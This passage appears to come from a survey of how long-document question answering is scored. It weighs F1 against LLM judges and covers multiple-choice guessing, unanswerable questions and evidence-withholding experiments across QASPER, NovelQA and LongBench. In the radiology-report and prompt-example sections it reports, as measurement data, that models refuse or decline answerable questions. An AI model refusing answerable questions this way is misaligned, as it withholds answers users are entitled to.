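*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) graded answers to NarrativeQA questions with both F1 and a judge, GPT-4o. The judge gave each answer 0 to 3 points for correctness and 0 or 1 for fluency, and *HELMET* multiplied the two and rescaled the result to a range of 0 to 100. On F1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.2, behind the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B at 23.8, because Claude tended to surround its answers with conversational text. The judge put Claude ahead, 43.3 to 36.7. The two scales are not comparable, so the rise from 16.2 to 43.3 doesn't measure how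 much F1 understated the quality of Claude's answers, but the change in order shows that F1 can rank models by the style of their answers.

The judge makes errors of its own. Its instructions allow full marks for an answer longer than the reference if everything in it is relevant. This removes the penalty for length, but the judge is not given the book, so it cannot check whether the extra details are true. It also cannot recognise a good answer that the references missed.

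Yen and colleagues compared the judge with people on summaries rather than on these answers. They took ten summaries from each of two datasets and checked five of the judge's decisions about key points in each summary. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for novels and 0.72 for legal cases. Most disagreements were over partly supported points, where the judge was more lenient than people about missing details such as the names of judges or government departments. If the same leniency applies to question answering, it probably helps abstractive answers more, since they usually contain more details that a model can leave out.

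### Agreement with people on long documents

Bonomo and colleagues collected answers from seven models to 500 LiteraryQA questions about books, and two of the researchers rated every answer from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each automatic method's ranking of the models matched the ranking from the human ratings. A τ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

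| Grading method | Agreement with people (τ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| Token F1 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, references only | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, references only | 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.81 |
| Prometheus 2 as judge, references only | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
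| GPT-4.1 as judge, with a summary of the book | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, with a summary | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
| Prometheus 2 as judge, with a summary | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

Seven models form 21 pairs. A τ of 0.06 means that F1 ordered about 11 of these pairs the same way people did and 10 the opposite way, which is little better than chance. The best judge agreed with people on about 18 of the 21. The intervals are wide and overlap because there are only seven models, so the table is better evidence that F1 is poor than that any particular judge is good.

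Judges given only the references did no better than METEOR, an older method that needs no judge. They outperformed it only when they were also given a summary of the book. Bonomo and colleagues think this is because many questions have several valid answers, and a judge with the summary can accept one that isn't among the references.

The scoring method affects which model looks best. On LiteraryQA, NExtLong-8B had the highest F1 but the lowest score from Prometheus 2, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score from Prometheus 2 but came sixth of seven on F1. Answer length was part of the reason. Haiku's F1 was higher when its answers were close in length to the reference answers than when they were much longer or shorter, while its Prometheus 2 scores varied much less.

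A scoring method that ranks models well can still score individual answers inaccurately. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that models' ratings agree closely with people's when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. The distinction also matters for question answering, though the task is different. A judge that gave every model ten extra points on abstractive questions would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the gap between extractive and abstractive scores by ten points. To trust the size of that gap, researchers would need to have people grade a sample of answers to each kind of question and check that the judge is equally strict on both.

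Judges can also compare two models' answers side by side. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) found that this separates models more reliably than scoring each answer separately. However, it produces a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one model wins. A model can win most comparisons even if both models fail most of the abstractive questions, so a win rate is a poor measure of how hard the questions are.

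### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests such as LongBench v2 and QuALITY avoid the wording problem, and a correct choice earns the same credit for either kind of question. However, a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. If it knows 80% of the extractive answers and 40% of the abstractive ones, it scores 85% and 55%, so a true gap of 40 points looks like 30. Correcting for pure guessing is simple, but models can also rule out implausible options. A model that can always eliminate two of the four guesses right half the time, which shrinks the gap in the example to 20 points. Since the number of plausible options varies from question to question, no single correction works for a whole test.

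Options can also remove steps from an abstractive question. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions for *Omanic* and tested models on them without supplying any documents. One question asks which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. A reader is supposed to identify the author as Bernard Shaw, identify his country as Ireland, calculate 35 combinations, and find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. But all four options are Irish parties, so a model that sees them can skip the first two steps, which it would need if the question had no options.

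Gu and colleagues had annotators rate this risk. On a scale of 1 to 5, the questions averaged 4.18 for not giving away their answers. A 4 means the chain of reasoning is intact but a model might still narrow the options by elimination.

The questions were also asked without options and the answers scored with F1, which changed how some models ranked. The table shows three Claude models under two sets of instructions, one asking for the answer alone and the other asking the model to reason step by step before answering.

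| Model | Instructions | Multiple choice (%) | F1 | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer only | 61.97 | 16.00 | 332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer only | 51.24 | 34.04 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Answer only | 55.43 | 37.15 | 611 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Step by step | 76.68 | 55.44 | 1,469 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step by step | 75.88 | 54.89 | 1,379 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Step by step | 73.11 | 32.27 | 1,812 |

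When the models were told to give only the answer, Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by almost 11 points on multiple choice but trailed it by 18 on F1. When they reasoned step by step, they scored nearly the same on both measures. The gaps more likely came from how the models presented their answers than from a difference in ability, which would not disappear when the prompt changed.

Gu and colleagues give a similar explanation for a different case. With step-by-step instructions, Sonnet 4.6 improved on multiple choice while its F1 fell. They read its responses and found that the final answer was often inside long prose, where the grading program could not extract it. The same may have happened to Opus 4.5, which wrote four times as much as Sonnet 4.5 when asked for the answer alone. If it used the extra text to reason despite the instructions, that could also have helped it choose the right option.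 But length can't fully explain the result, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote even more under the same instructions and had the highest F1 of the three.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B shows the effect of format more clearly. Its F1 rose from 13.71 with answer-only instructions to 51.08 with step-by-step ones, while its multiple-choice score fell slightly, from 75.92% to 72.67%. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would conclude that step-by-step reasoning had made the model far better at these questions.

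### Questions with no answer

Some tests include questions that the document does not answer, to check whether a model declines to answer them. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 such questions to SQuAD, written to resemble the answerable ones. A strong system of the time scored 86% F1 on the original dataset and 66% on the new one.

Under the usual scoring rule, a model scores 1 for declining an unanswerable question and 0 for answering one or for declining an answerable question. A model that declined every question would therefore have an average score equal to the share of unanswerable questions. According to the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), that share ranges from 1.3% in CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, to 50% in the version of MuSiQue that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable one.

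More selective caution can also raise scores. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) added a hint to the prompt that the question might have no answer. Models then did slightly worse on the answerable questions but recognised more of the unanswerable ones, and their overall scores rose. From the overall score alone, a reader might think the models had become better at finding answers.

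The score also depends on what counts as declining to answer. The same researchers used a list of phrases such as "N/A", "IDK" and "Answer not in context". *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a much broader definition, which includes detailed responses that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. A cautious partial answer could therefore count as declining in one test and as a wrong answer in another.

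*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) measured how much information a single score can leave out. The study gave 13 models 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians had written the questions from the referral without seeing the report, and 154 of the questions (25.1%) had no answer in it. For the rest, the model had to copy the relevant span. F1 combines recognizing unanswerable questions and copying the right span into one number, much as some tests of search systems combine answer quality and citation quality.

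Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick had almost the same F1, 0.717 and 0.710. Sonnet answered about 18 of the 154 unanswerable questions and Maverick about 35. Sonnet also declined about 59 of the 460 answerable questions, compared with 28 for Maverick. In the overall score, Sonnet's extra refusals on answerable questions nearly cancelled out its advantage on unanswerable ones.

Sinha and McDonald then tested adding worked examples to the prompt. They split each change in F1 into two parts. The first covers answerable questions that the model answered both with and without the examples, so it measures only how well the model copied the right words. The second covers questions that the model answered with one prompt but not the other.

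Adding an example of an unanswerable question after two answerable ones lowered average F1 by 0.0126. Changes in whether the models answered or refused contributed −0.0127, and changes in the quality of the copied answers contributed +0.0001. Across the 13 models, the example led to 272 new refusals of answerable questions, and about three quarters of the answers these replaced had scored at least 0.5. The models also gave a net 55 fewer false answers, with one model accounting for 34 of that reduction.

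These reports are short and the answers are copied, so the study does not show how often models decline abstractive questions about long documents, but it suggests a way to check. A model may decline an abstractive question because no passage states the answer outright, and F1 gives that refusal the same score as an answer with faulty reasoning. Reporting refusals separately for each kind of question would show how much of the gap in scores comes from refusals.

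## Score gaps in datasets that contain both kinds

The simplest way to measure the gap is to give the same models both kinds of question and compare their scores. QASPER has separate scores for copied and freely worded answers. NovelQA, a test on whole novels, and LongBench Pro instead have separate scores for questions that need one part of a text and questions that need several.

### Copied and freely worded answers in QASPER

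Dasigi and colleagues trained LED, a 2020 model, on QASPER's questions and gave it the full papers. LED could read 16,000 tokens, enough for 99% of the papers. The researchers left out questions that depend on figures or tables. On the test questions, LED scored 30.96 F1 (out of 100) where the reference answer was copied from the paper and 15.76 where the annotator wrote it in their own words. People scored 58.92 and 39.71 when each annotator's answers were graded against the others'.

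The human score was a third lower on freely worded answers than on copied ones, while LED's score was almost 50% lower. LED reached 53% of the human score on copied answers (30.96 ÷ 58.92) but only 40% on freely worded ones (15.76 ÷ 39.71). If scores dropped only because F1 gives reworded answers lower scores, LED should have reached about the same share of the human score on both.

The human scores also give a rough estimate of how much grading contributes to the gap. People's score on freely worded answers was 0.674 times their score on copied ones. If LED's score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 20.9 (30.96 × 0.674), 5 points higher than it was. So about 10 points of LED's 15-point gap match the human drop, and the other 5 are beyond it.

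This split could be wrong in either direction. Annotators who word their answers freely may also disagree more about the content, in which case the grading accounts for less than 10 points. But LED's wording may differ from an annotator's more than another annotator's would, in which case the grading lowers LED's score more than it lowers human scores. The human scores are also underestimates, because each person's answer was compared with fewer references than the model's was.

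Dasigi and colleagues also read 67 answers with an F1 below 10 from a version of LED that they had trained to also select evidence. Four were correct. Of the other 63, 31 had copied reference answers and 24 had freely worded ones, although copied answers are more than twice as common in the dataset. The most common error in these 55 cases (34.5%) was calling an answerable question unanswerable. The researchers did not count these errors separately for each kind of answer, so it is unclear whether they contribute to the gap.

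### Later results on QASPER

Later studies that report QASPER scores by answer form mostly tested RAG systems. The table puts them next to LED and people.

| System | Text given to the model | Copied answers (F1) | Freely worded answers (F1) | Freely worded ÷ copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, 2021 study | Full paper | 30.96 | 15.76 | 0.51 |
| LED, retrained in 2022 | Full paper | 32.50 | 14.91 | 0.46 |
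| UnifiedQA, 2022 | Top-ranked paragraph | 41.79 | 25.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five passages | 29.6 | 13.0 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Passages and summaries | 28.0 | 22.9 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Five passages | 25.7 | 13.9 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Passages and summaries | 24.0 | 20.2 | 0.84 |
| People | Full paper | 58.92 | 39.71 | 0.67 |

The 2022 results come from *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (McDonald, Tsan and colleagues). One model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and a second, UnifiedQA, answered from the top-ranked one. The researchers dropped the unanswerable questions and retrained LED without them to make the comparison fair.

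UnifiedQA, given one paragraph, scored over 10 points higher on QASPER's freely worded answers than LED did with the whole paper. The search step explains only part of this gap, because UnifiedQA was also the stronger reader. Still, most of these questions probably don't require scattered evidence, since a system limited to one paragraph could hardly have gained so much if they did. This is expected because QASPER's "abstractive" label records only how an answer is worded.

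Training also widened the gap, from 12 points to 16. Before McDonald and colleagues trained UnifiedQA on QASPER's answers, it scored 35.11 on copied answers and 22.74 on freely worded ones with the same search model. Training added 6.7 points to the first score and 2.8 to the second. A likely reason is that a model can learn where annotators tend to begin and end a copied span, while freely worded answers follow less of a pattern.

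*DTCRS* (Luo, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures by answer form, for two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The plain version of its system uses a search step to pick five passages of up to 500 tokens each. The other version also groups related passages, has a model summarise each group, and searches the passages and summaries together.

Adding summaries for every question shrank GPT-4o-mini's gap from 16.6 points to 5.1, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's from 11.8 to 3.8. Almost all of the change came from higher scores on freely worded answers, while scores on copied answers fell slightly. F1 penalized rewording equally in both versions, so the improvement must have come from the text the models received. Why that text helped is less clear. The version with summaries could pass up to 3,500 tokens to the model, compared with about 2,500 for plain search. Summaries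 are also condensed and reworded, so a model that reuses their wording may write answers that look more like an annotator's.

Luo and colleagues recommend a third version, in which a model first decides whether a question needs summaries. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 41.3 on copied answers and 23.6 on freely worded ones. They explain the first score by saying that plain search suits copied answers better, but on those questions plain search scored only 29.6 and summaries 28.0. A system that chooses between the two could reach 41.3 only by consistently picking the better one for each question, which seems unlikely for a classifier that sees just the question and a table of contents. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the comparison between the two simpler versions is more useful.

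Scores from different studies are not strictly comparable. Luo and colleagues count 501 test questions as extractive and 513 as abstractive, but in the original count of answers, copied answers outnumber freely worded ones by two to one. Annotators may answer the same question in different forms, so the totals depend on how a researcher assigns each question to a group. Scores also depend on training. With plain search, GPT-4o-mini scored lower than the 2022 system on both kinds of answer, although it is a far more capable model. It had not been trained to imitate QASPER's annotators, and such imitation raises F1 scores.

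The classifier also marked more than 20% of the questions in QASPER and QuALITY as needing several sections, but almost none in NarrativeQA. Luo and colleagues give "Who is Eve?" as a typical NarrativeQA question. NarrativeQA is abstractive by answer form, but by this count nearly all its questions are extractive by evidence demand. Summaries helped little there, as one would expect if most questions are lookups. The system scored 26.0 on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, while plain search scored 26.5.

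### One passage or several in whole novels

Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *NovelQA*, tested models on 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, with an average length of more than 200,000 tokens. Most of the question writers were students of English literature, and they wrote about books they had already read. The labels describe evidence demand:

- Single-hop questions (986) need one sentence or a few adjacent ones.
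- Multi-hop questions (807) need several paragraphs or chapters. Many of them have no chain of dependent steps, only scattered evidence.
- Detail questions (512) need one or two adjacent sentences about something too minor to affect the plot, such as how many candles a servant lit for a dinner in *Les Misérables*.

The models wrote short answers, and GPT-4 judged each one right or wrong. The scores by type are for models from late 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 got 63.9% of single-hop questions right and 32.8% of multi-hop ones. Claude 2.1 got 65.5% and 30.3%. InternLM2-Chat-20b, a weaker open model, had a smaller gap, at 40.6% and 29.3%.

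Detail questions need only one passage, yet GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both got just under 38% of them right. InternLM2-Chat-20b did worse on them (24.7%) than on multi-hop questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that minor details are hard because the rest of the novel doesn't reinforce them, and because films and reviews of famous books leave them out, so models rarely see them in training. If so, some of the high scores on single-hop questions may come from models remembering the plot from training.

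Another reason is that 206 of the detail questions are about meaning. Many of these paraphrase a sentence and ask which chapter contains it. GPT-4 got 12.9% of the 206 right, which implies about 54% on the other detail questions. The low score on meaning is mostly a failure to find the sentence, since the only other step is to match it to its chapter heading.

The multi-hop score also depends heavily on one type of question. Of the 807 multi-hop questions, 463 ask how many times something happens, such as how often Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*. The table compares scores within each topic.

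| Topic | Multi-hop questions | GPT-4, multi-hop (%) | GPT-4, single-hop (%) | Claude 2.1, multi-hop (%) | Claude 2.1, single-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 69 | 57.8 | 66.1 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Plot | 64 | 52.5 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 68.0 |
| Setting | 24 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 82.6 | 59.6 |
| Meaning | 34 | 61.8 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| Relationships | 119 | 45.3 | 21.4 | 40.0 | 23.1 |
| Number of times | 463 | 21.2 | None | 17.1 | None |
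| Range of years or places | 34 | 18.2 | None | 18.5 | None |
| All topics | 807 | 32.8 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 65.5 |

As expected, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both did better on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones when the questions were about character or plot. On meaning and relationships, both did better on the multi-hop questions, though only 14 single-hop questions concern relationships. On setting, GPT-4 scored about the same on both kinds, while Claude 2.1 did much better on the multi-hop ones.

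The overall gap is so large partly because single-hop and multi-hop questions cover different topics. About two thirds of single-hop questions concern plot or character, compared with a sixth of multi-hop questions. If the multi-hop questions had the same mix of topics as the single-hop ones, GPT-4's score on them would be about 56% instead of 33%. Its gap would shrink from 31 points to 8, and Claude 2.1's from 35 to 5. These estimates rest on small groups, such as the 24 questions on setting, so the exact figures are unreliable.

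The counting questions are still relevant, because counting every kiss in a novel requires finding all of them, which is about as much evidence as a question can demand. But a model can miss some kisses, find every kiss and miscount, or answer "multiple times" when the reference answer is a number. The score alone doesn't distinguish these failures.

Missing text explains less of the gap than one might expect. Claude 2.1's gap was slightly larger than GPT-4's, even though Claude 2.1 lost less text. Wang and colleagues cut the end off any novel that was too long for a model, and 18.4% of the evidence lies more than 130,000 tokens into a book, beyond GPT-4's window. Claude 2.1 had a window of 200,000 tokens, and only 6.4% of the evidence lies beyond 210,000. If each passage had an independent 18.4% chance of being cut, a question that needs two passages would lose at least one of them 33% of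 the time (1 − 0.816²), which should widen GPT-4's gap.

The grading of written answers doesn't explain much of the gap either. When Claude 2.1 chose from four options instead of writing its answers, it scored 81.2% on single-hop questions and 58.2% on multi-hop ones. After correction for guessing, the scores are about 75% and 44%, a gap of 31 points, compared with 35 for written answers.

Wang and colleagues also had people answer 100 questions about five novels they had read. They got 90% right when writing answers and 97% when choosing from options. The strongest model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got 62.3% and 77.9%. The human scores combine all question types, so model and human scores can't be compared on each kind of question, as they can with QASPER.

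### Part of the document or all of it

LongBench Pro compares newer models, mostly from 2025, on a more closely matched set of tasks. Its 1,500 items fall into 11 families, each with at least one "partial" task, which needs evidence from only part of the text, and at least one "full" task, which needs evidence from all of it. In the sequencing family, for example, the partial task is to put the sentences of one shuffled paragraph back in order, and the full task is to reorder the sections of a whole article.

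Chen and colleagues found that every model they compared on this point scored 7.32 to 10.84 points lower (out of 100) on the full tasks. The highest overall scores in the study were 73.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.6 for GPT-5 and 69.9 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues reported no human scores.

The gap is much smaller than NovelQA's 31 to 35 points, and close to GPT-4's remaining gap on NovelQA when the topics match. This doesn't prove that matching explains the difference, because the models are also newer, the texts are different, and many tasks give partial credit.

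Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that finding evidence in long texts was not its main difficulty. Its score fell only from 74.5 on texts of about 8,000 tokens to 71.8 on texts of about 256,000. If it often failed to find the right passages, its score should have fallen further on texts 32 times as long. This argument does not apply to most other models, whose scores did decline with length.

Scores varied more by type of task than by how much of the text the task required. Models averaged above 80 on retrieving and ordering items, 57.7 on grouping and counting them, and below 49 on finding contradictions and errors. Each of these families contains both partial and full tasks. The spread across families was more than 30 points, about three times the gap between partial and full tasks.

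The two groups are not exactly matched. Three families, including the difficult ones for grouping and for finding errors, have two full tasks for each partial one, so the full tasks draw a little more on hard material. Scoring also differs within the grouping family. In the partial task, the model lists the items in one category and is scored by F1. In one of the full tasks, it gives the percentage of documents in every category, and the figures must match the correct ones.

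### Differences in answer length and agreement

Differences in topic are easiest to see in NovelQA, but even LongBench Pro's paired tasks can have very different subjects. In one pair, the sample question that needs only one part of a text asks which subject categories a research paper belongs to. The sample question that needs the full text asks which description does not fit a man discussed by passengers on a coach. The second question also requires judging gossip and character, which would be harder even in a short passage.

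Abstractive answers often have more parts than extractive ones, so if a grader gives a single mark for the whole answer, an error in any part loses the mark. NovelQA asks for the years of the earliest and latest events in a novel, with one mark for both. GPT-4 scored 18.2% on its questions about such ranges. A model that got each year right 43% of the time, independently, would get both right about 18% of the time (0.43²). The same answers would score 43% if each year were marked separately.

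QASPER's annotators also agreed with one another much less on freely worded answers. In LongBench v2, people correctly answered 55% of questions on a single document and 36% of questions on several documents. A lower human score can mean that the questions are harder or that the reference answers are more debatable, and either would lower a model's score too.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) avoids some of these problems by using two sets of questions with the same answer form and grading. It gives models single-hop questions from SQuAD and multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, and mixes the necessary passages with unrelated ones from the same dataset. The answers to both are short spans, which a program checks by matching text. But different people wrote the two sets of questions. And because a reader can answer many HotpotQA questions in one step, similar scores on the two sets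 would not show that a model is good at combining passages.

### Recent scores on tests without simple lookups

Some newer tests have no extractive questions, so they cannot measure a gap, but they show how well models now do on abstractive questions. The scores in the table come from different generations of models.

| Test | When the scores date from | Top model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
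| LongBench v2 | December 2024 | o1-preview | 57.7% | 53.7% within 15 minutes |
| AA-LCR | August 2025 | o3 | 69.3% | Typically 40–60% on the first attempt |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Late 2026 | Kimi K3 (Max) | 88.7% | Not reported |

Bai and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 on LongBench v2, where random guessing would score 25%. Only o1-preview beat the human experts, and its 4-point lead on 503 questions could be due to chance. The experts worked under a time limit, and a reader with a full day for each question would presumably score higher.

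All the models except GLM-4-Plus did slightly worse when a question covered several documents instead of one. GPT-4o scored 48.6% on single-document questions and 44.0% on multi-document questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.6% and 35.2%, and GLM-4-Plus scored 41.7% and 42.4%. With 175 single-document questions and 125 multi-document questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. The number of documents is also a poor guide to how much evidence a question requires, because a question about one novel may require many passages that are far apart.

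Scores on AA-LCR, whose questions all require information from more than one document, have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in August 2025, o3 led with 69.3%, followed by Grok 4 with 68% and a version of Qwen3 with 67%. On the later *AA-LCR v1.1*, Kimi K3 (Max) leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The version change may account for some of the rise. The order of the top three means little, because on 100 questions a score near 88% has a standard error of about 3 points.

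The best model on AA-LCR, Kimi K3, scores 88.7%, so it could score at most 11.3 points higher on extractive questions about similar documents. Some of its errors may be due to faults in the reference answers. The 11.3-point limit applies to document sets of about 100,000 tokens, mostly company reports, and not to novels or texts ten times as long.

Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* lists a top score of 82.8% on the 100 public questions. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended*, which adds 89 of the company's own tasks, lists a top score of 74.4%. The new tasks may be harder, but models may also have been trained on the public questions, which have been available since 2025.

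Results on the two tests also differ on how much long reasoning helps. On LongBench v2, o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o. Open models scored 3.4 points higher on average when Bai and colleagues told them to reason step by step. But at AA-LCR's launch, GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length first, outperformed DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, which do. GPT-4.1 had a context window of 1 million tokens, and Artificial Analysis cites large windows as the advantage of such models. A model that handles long input poorly may start reasoning without some of the evidence, and reasoning for longer will not recover what it missed.

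## Experiments that withhold the document or supply the evidence

A model that misses the evidence can get the same score as one that finds it and reasons badly. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing what the model reads. Some ask the question without the document, while others give the model only the gold evidence so that it doesn't have to search.

### Separating finding from answering

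These experiments treat a score as a mix of two situations. Let r be the chance that a model finds all the evidence a question needs, a its average score when it does, and g its average score when it does not. Then:

score = r × a + (1 − r) × g

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding any one passage, independently of the others. Then r is 0.90 for a question that needs one passage and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, for a question that needs four. If a is 0.9 and g is 0.2 for both questions, the model scores 83% on the first and 66% on the second. The 17-point gap comes entirely from finding the passages, because the model answers both questions equally well once it has them.

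In real documents, finding one passage affects the chance of finding another. A model that finds one paragraph will probably also find its neighbours, which raises r for questions with clustered evidence. Other passages are hard to recognise until the reader has seen an earlier one, which lowers r. Search systems find some of the evidence more often than all of it, but the size of the gap depends on the documents.

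A closed-book test gives an estimate of g, and a test with only the gold evidence gives an estimate of a. With the ordinary score, that is enough to work out r:

r = (score − g) ÷ (a − g)

For example, a model that scores 60% with the whole document, 20% without it and 80% with the gold evidence has an r of 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67.

Both estimates are rough. If a model has found three of the four passages it needs, those three may help it guess or may mislead it, so its accuracy may differ from that of a model with no document. Supplying only the gold evidence can also make the reasoning easier. In the question about which plant made the recalled pump, a reader given only pages 30 and 112 will very likely notice the connection between them, so *a* will be too high for questions with several hops.

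### Taking the document away

In *AttenWalker*, Nie, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained the LED model on QASPER with the full papers and, separately, with the questions alone. The table shows F1 on the development questions, which are separate from the test questions discussed earlier.

| Type of answer | With the paper | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 32.49 | 3.45 |
| Freely worded | 13.40 | 4.05 |
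| Yes or no | 68.90 | 64.84 |
| Unanswerable | 39.22 | 78.95 |
| All | 34.23 | 22.75 |

Without the paper, LED could answer almost none of the questions whose answers are copied from the paper or freely worded. Its F1 on these questions was 3 or 4, about what a model might get from matching a few common words. Withholding the paper lowered F1 by 29 points for copied answers and by only 9 for freely worded ones. Freely worded answers scored low even with the paper, partly because F1 penalises rewording, so their score had less room to fall. The smaller drop therefore does not show that they depend less on the paper.

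Without the paper, the yes/no score barely changed, because a model can do fairly well by always choosing the more common answer. The score on unanswerable questions doubled, because "Unanswerable" is a reasonable reply to many questions when the paper is withheld, and it is always correct for these. Across all four types, LED kept two thirds of its score without reading the paper. Nie and colleagues therefore dropped the yes/no and unanswerable questions from their main experiments. Counting yes/no questions as abstractive would make the abstractive score much higher, but most of the increase would come from guessing.

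Dasigi and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison on the test questions. With the question alone, LED scored 5.91 on copied answers and 7.38 on freely worded ones. Adding the abstract raised these scores only to 7.97 and 8.25. This is expected, because the question writers had to avoid anything the abstract answered.

Models can answer questions without the text more easily when the subject is famous. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) withheld all the passages for HotpotQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B still got an F1 of 33 out of 100, compared with 56 when given the passages that the best search method picked. Four other small models scored between 23 and 30 without any passages.

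A high g can hide a difference in how well a model finds the relevant passages. In the example comparing one-passage and four-passage questions, raising g from 0.2 to 0.5 for only the four-passage questions would lift their score from 66% to 76% and shrink the gap from 17 points to 7. A comparison of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia with extractive questions about obscure documents could have this problem.

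Multiple choice raises g further. Random guessing would score 25% on QuALITY. The best model Pang and colleagues tested scored 43.3% from the questions and options alone, and 55.4% when it also received excerpts from the article. The model therefore gained about 60% of its lead over random guessing without seeing any of the article.

### Supplying the evidence in QASPER

Dasigi and colleagues also gave LED only the paragraphs that annotators had marked as evidence. The table combines the results with those from the other tests and shows r as estimated with the formula.

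| | Copied answers (F1) | Freely worded answers (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (g) | 5.91 | 7.38 | −1.47 |
| Full paper (score) | 30.96 | 15.76 | 15.20 |
| Gold evidence (a) | 54.20 | 24.95 | 29.25 |
| People, full paper | 58.92 | 39.71 | 19.21 |
| Estimated r for LED | 0.52 | 0.48 | |

Supplying the evidence almost doubled the gap between the two kinds of answer. The gap should have narrowed if freely worded answers were harder mainly because LED failed to find their evidence. The estimates of r suggest that LED found the evidence about half the time for both kinds, so failed searches lowered both scores and made the gap smaller. Supplying the evidence removed those failures and showed the full difference in how well LED could answer.

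The same figures imply that LED would have scored about 16.5 on freely worded answers, instead of 15.76, if r had been 0.52 for them too. If these rough estimates are right, a difference in finding the evidence accounts for less than 1 point of the 15-point gap with the full paper.

LED also did poorly in a separate test of finding evidence. When Dasigi and colleagues trained it to select the relevant paragraphs, its selections scored 29.85 against the annotators' choices, while people scored 71.62.

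Giving LED the gold evidence instead of the full paper closed 83% of the gap between its score and the human score on copied answers, but only 38% on freely worded ones. Dasigi and colleagues concluded that better evidence selection could close most of the gap between models and people, but this holds only for copied answers, which are the majority.

Wording accounts for part of the remaining difference. People score about a third lower on freely worded answers than on copied ones. If LED's score with gold evidence had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 36.5, so roughly 18 points of the 29-point gap match the human drop. The rest could come from weaker reasoning or from LED's choice of words.

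Two stronger models of the time showed the same pattern. With gold evidence, T5-large scored 65.59 on copied answers and 29.11 on freely worded ones, and UnifiedQA-large scored 67.23 and 28.92. Both scored higher than humans on copied answers and more than 10 points lower on freely worded ones. The human scores are underestimates, so the models may not have been better than people at copied answers.

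These comparisons are sound only if the scores in each row cover the same questions. LED's overall score with gold evidence, 44.96, matches the average of its scores on copied and freely worded answers if 68% of the answers are copied, which is the share of copied answers among these two types in the dataset. The overall scores of T5-large and UnifiedQA-large would match only if 85% of the answers were copied or if yes/no answers were included. Comparisons between LED and these two models are therefore less certain than comparisons of LED with itself. The human scores come only from the 40% of test questions with at least three reference answers.

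### Excerpts chosen with the correct answer

QuALITY does not mark which passages support each answer, so Pang and colleagues approximated them. Their ordinary search system used the question to select about 300 words from the article; here they searched with the correct answer instead, assuming this would find the passages that support it. The best result with these excerpts was 78.3% on the development questions, 15 points below human accuracy. Pang and colleagues concluded that relevant excerpts are not enough and that the questions require reasoning over the whole article.

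However, using the correct answer to search for the excerpt can give the answer away, because a model can pick the option that most resembles the excerpt. The results for two of the models suggest that this happened. RACE, in the table, is a set of school exam questions on short passages.

| Model | Training questions | No article (%) | Excerpt chosen with the question (%) | Excerpt chosen with the answer (%) |
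|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | QuALITY | 36.0 | 40.0 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | QuALITY | 38.1 | 45.1 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | RACE | 36.8 | 44.1 | 53.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | RACE | 38.3 | 53.5 | 57.5 |

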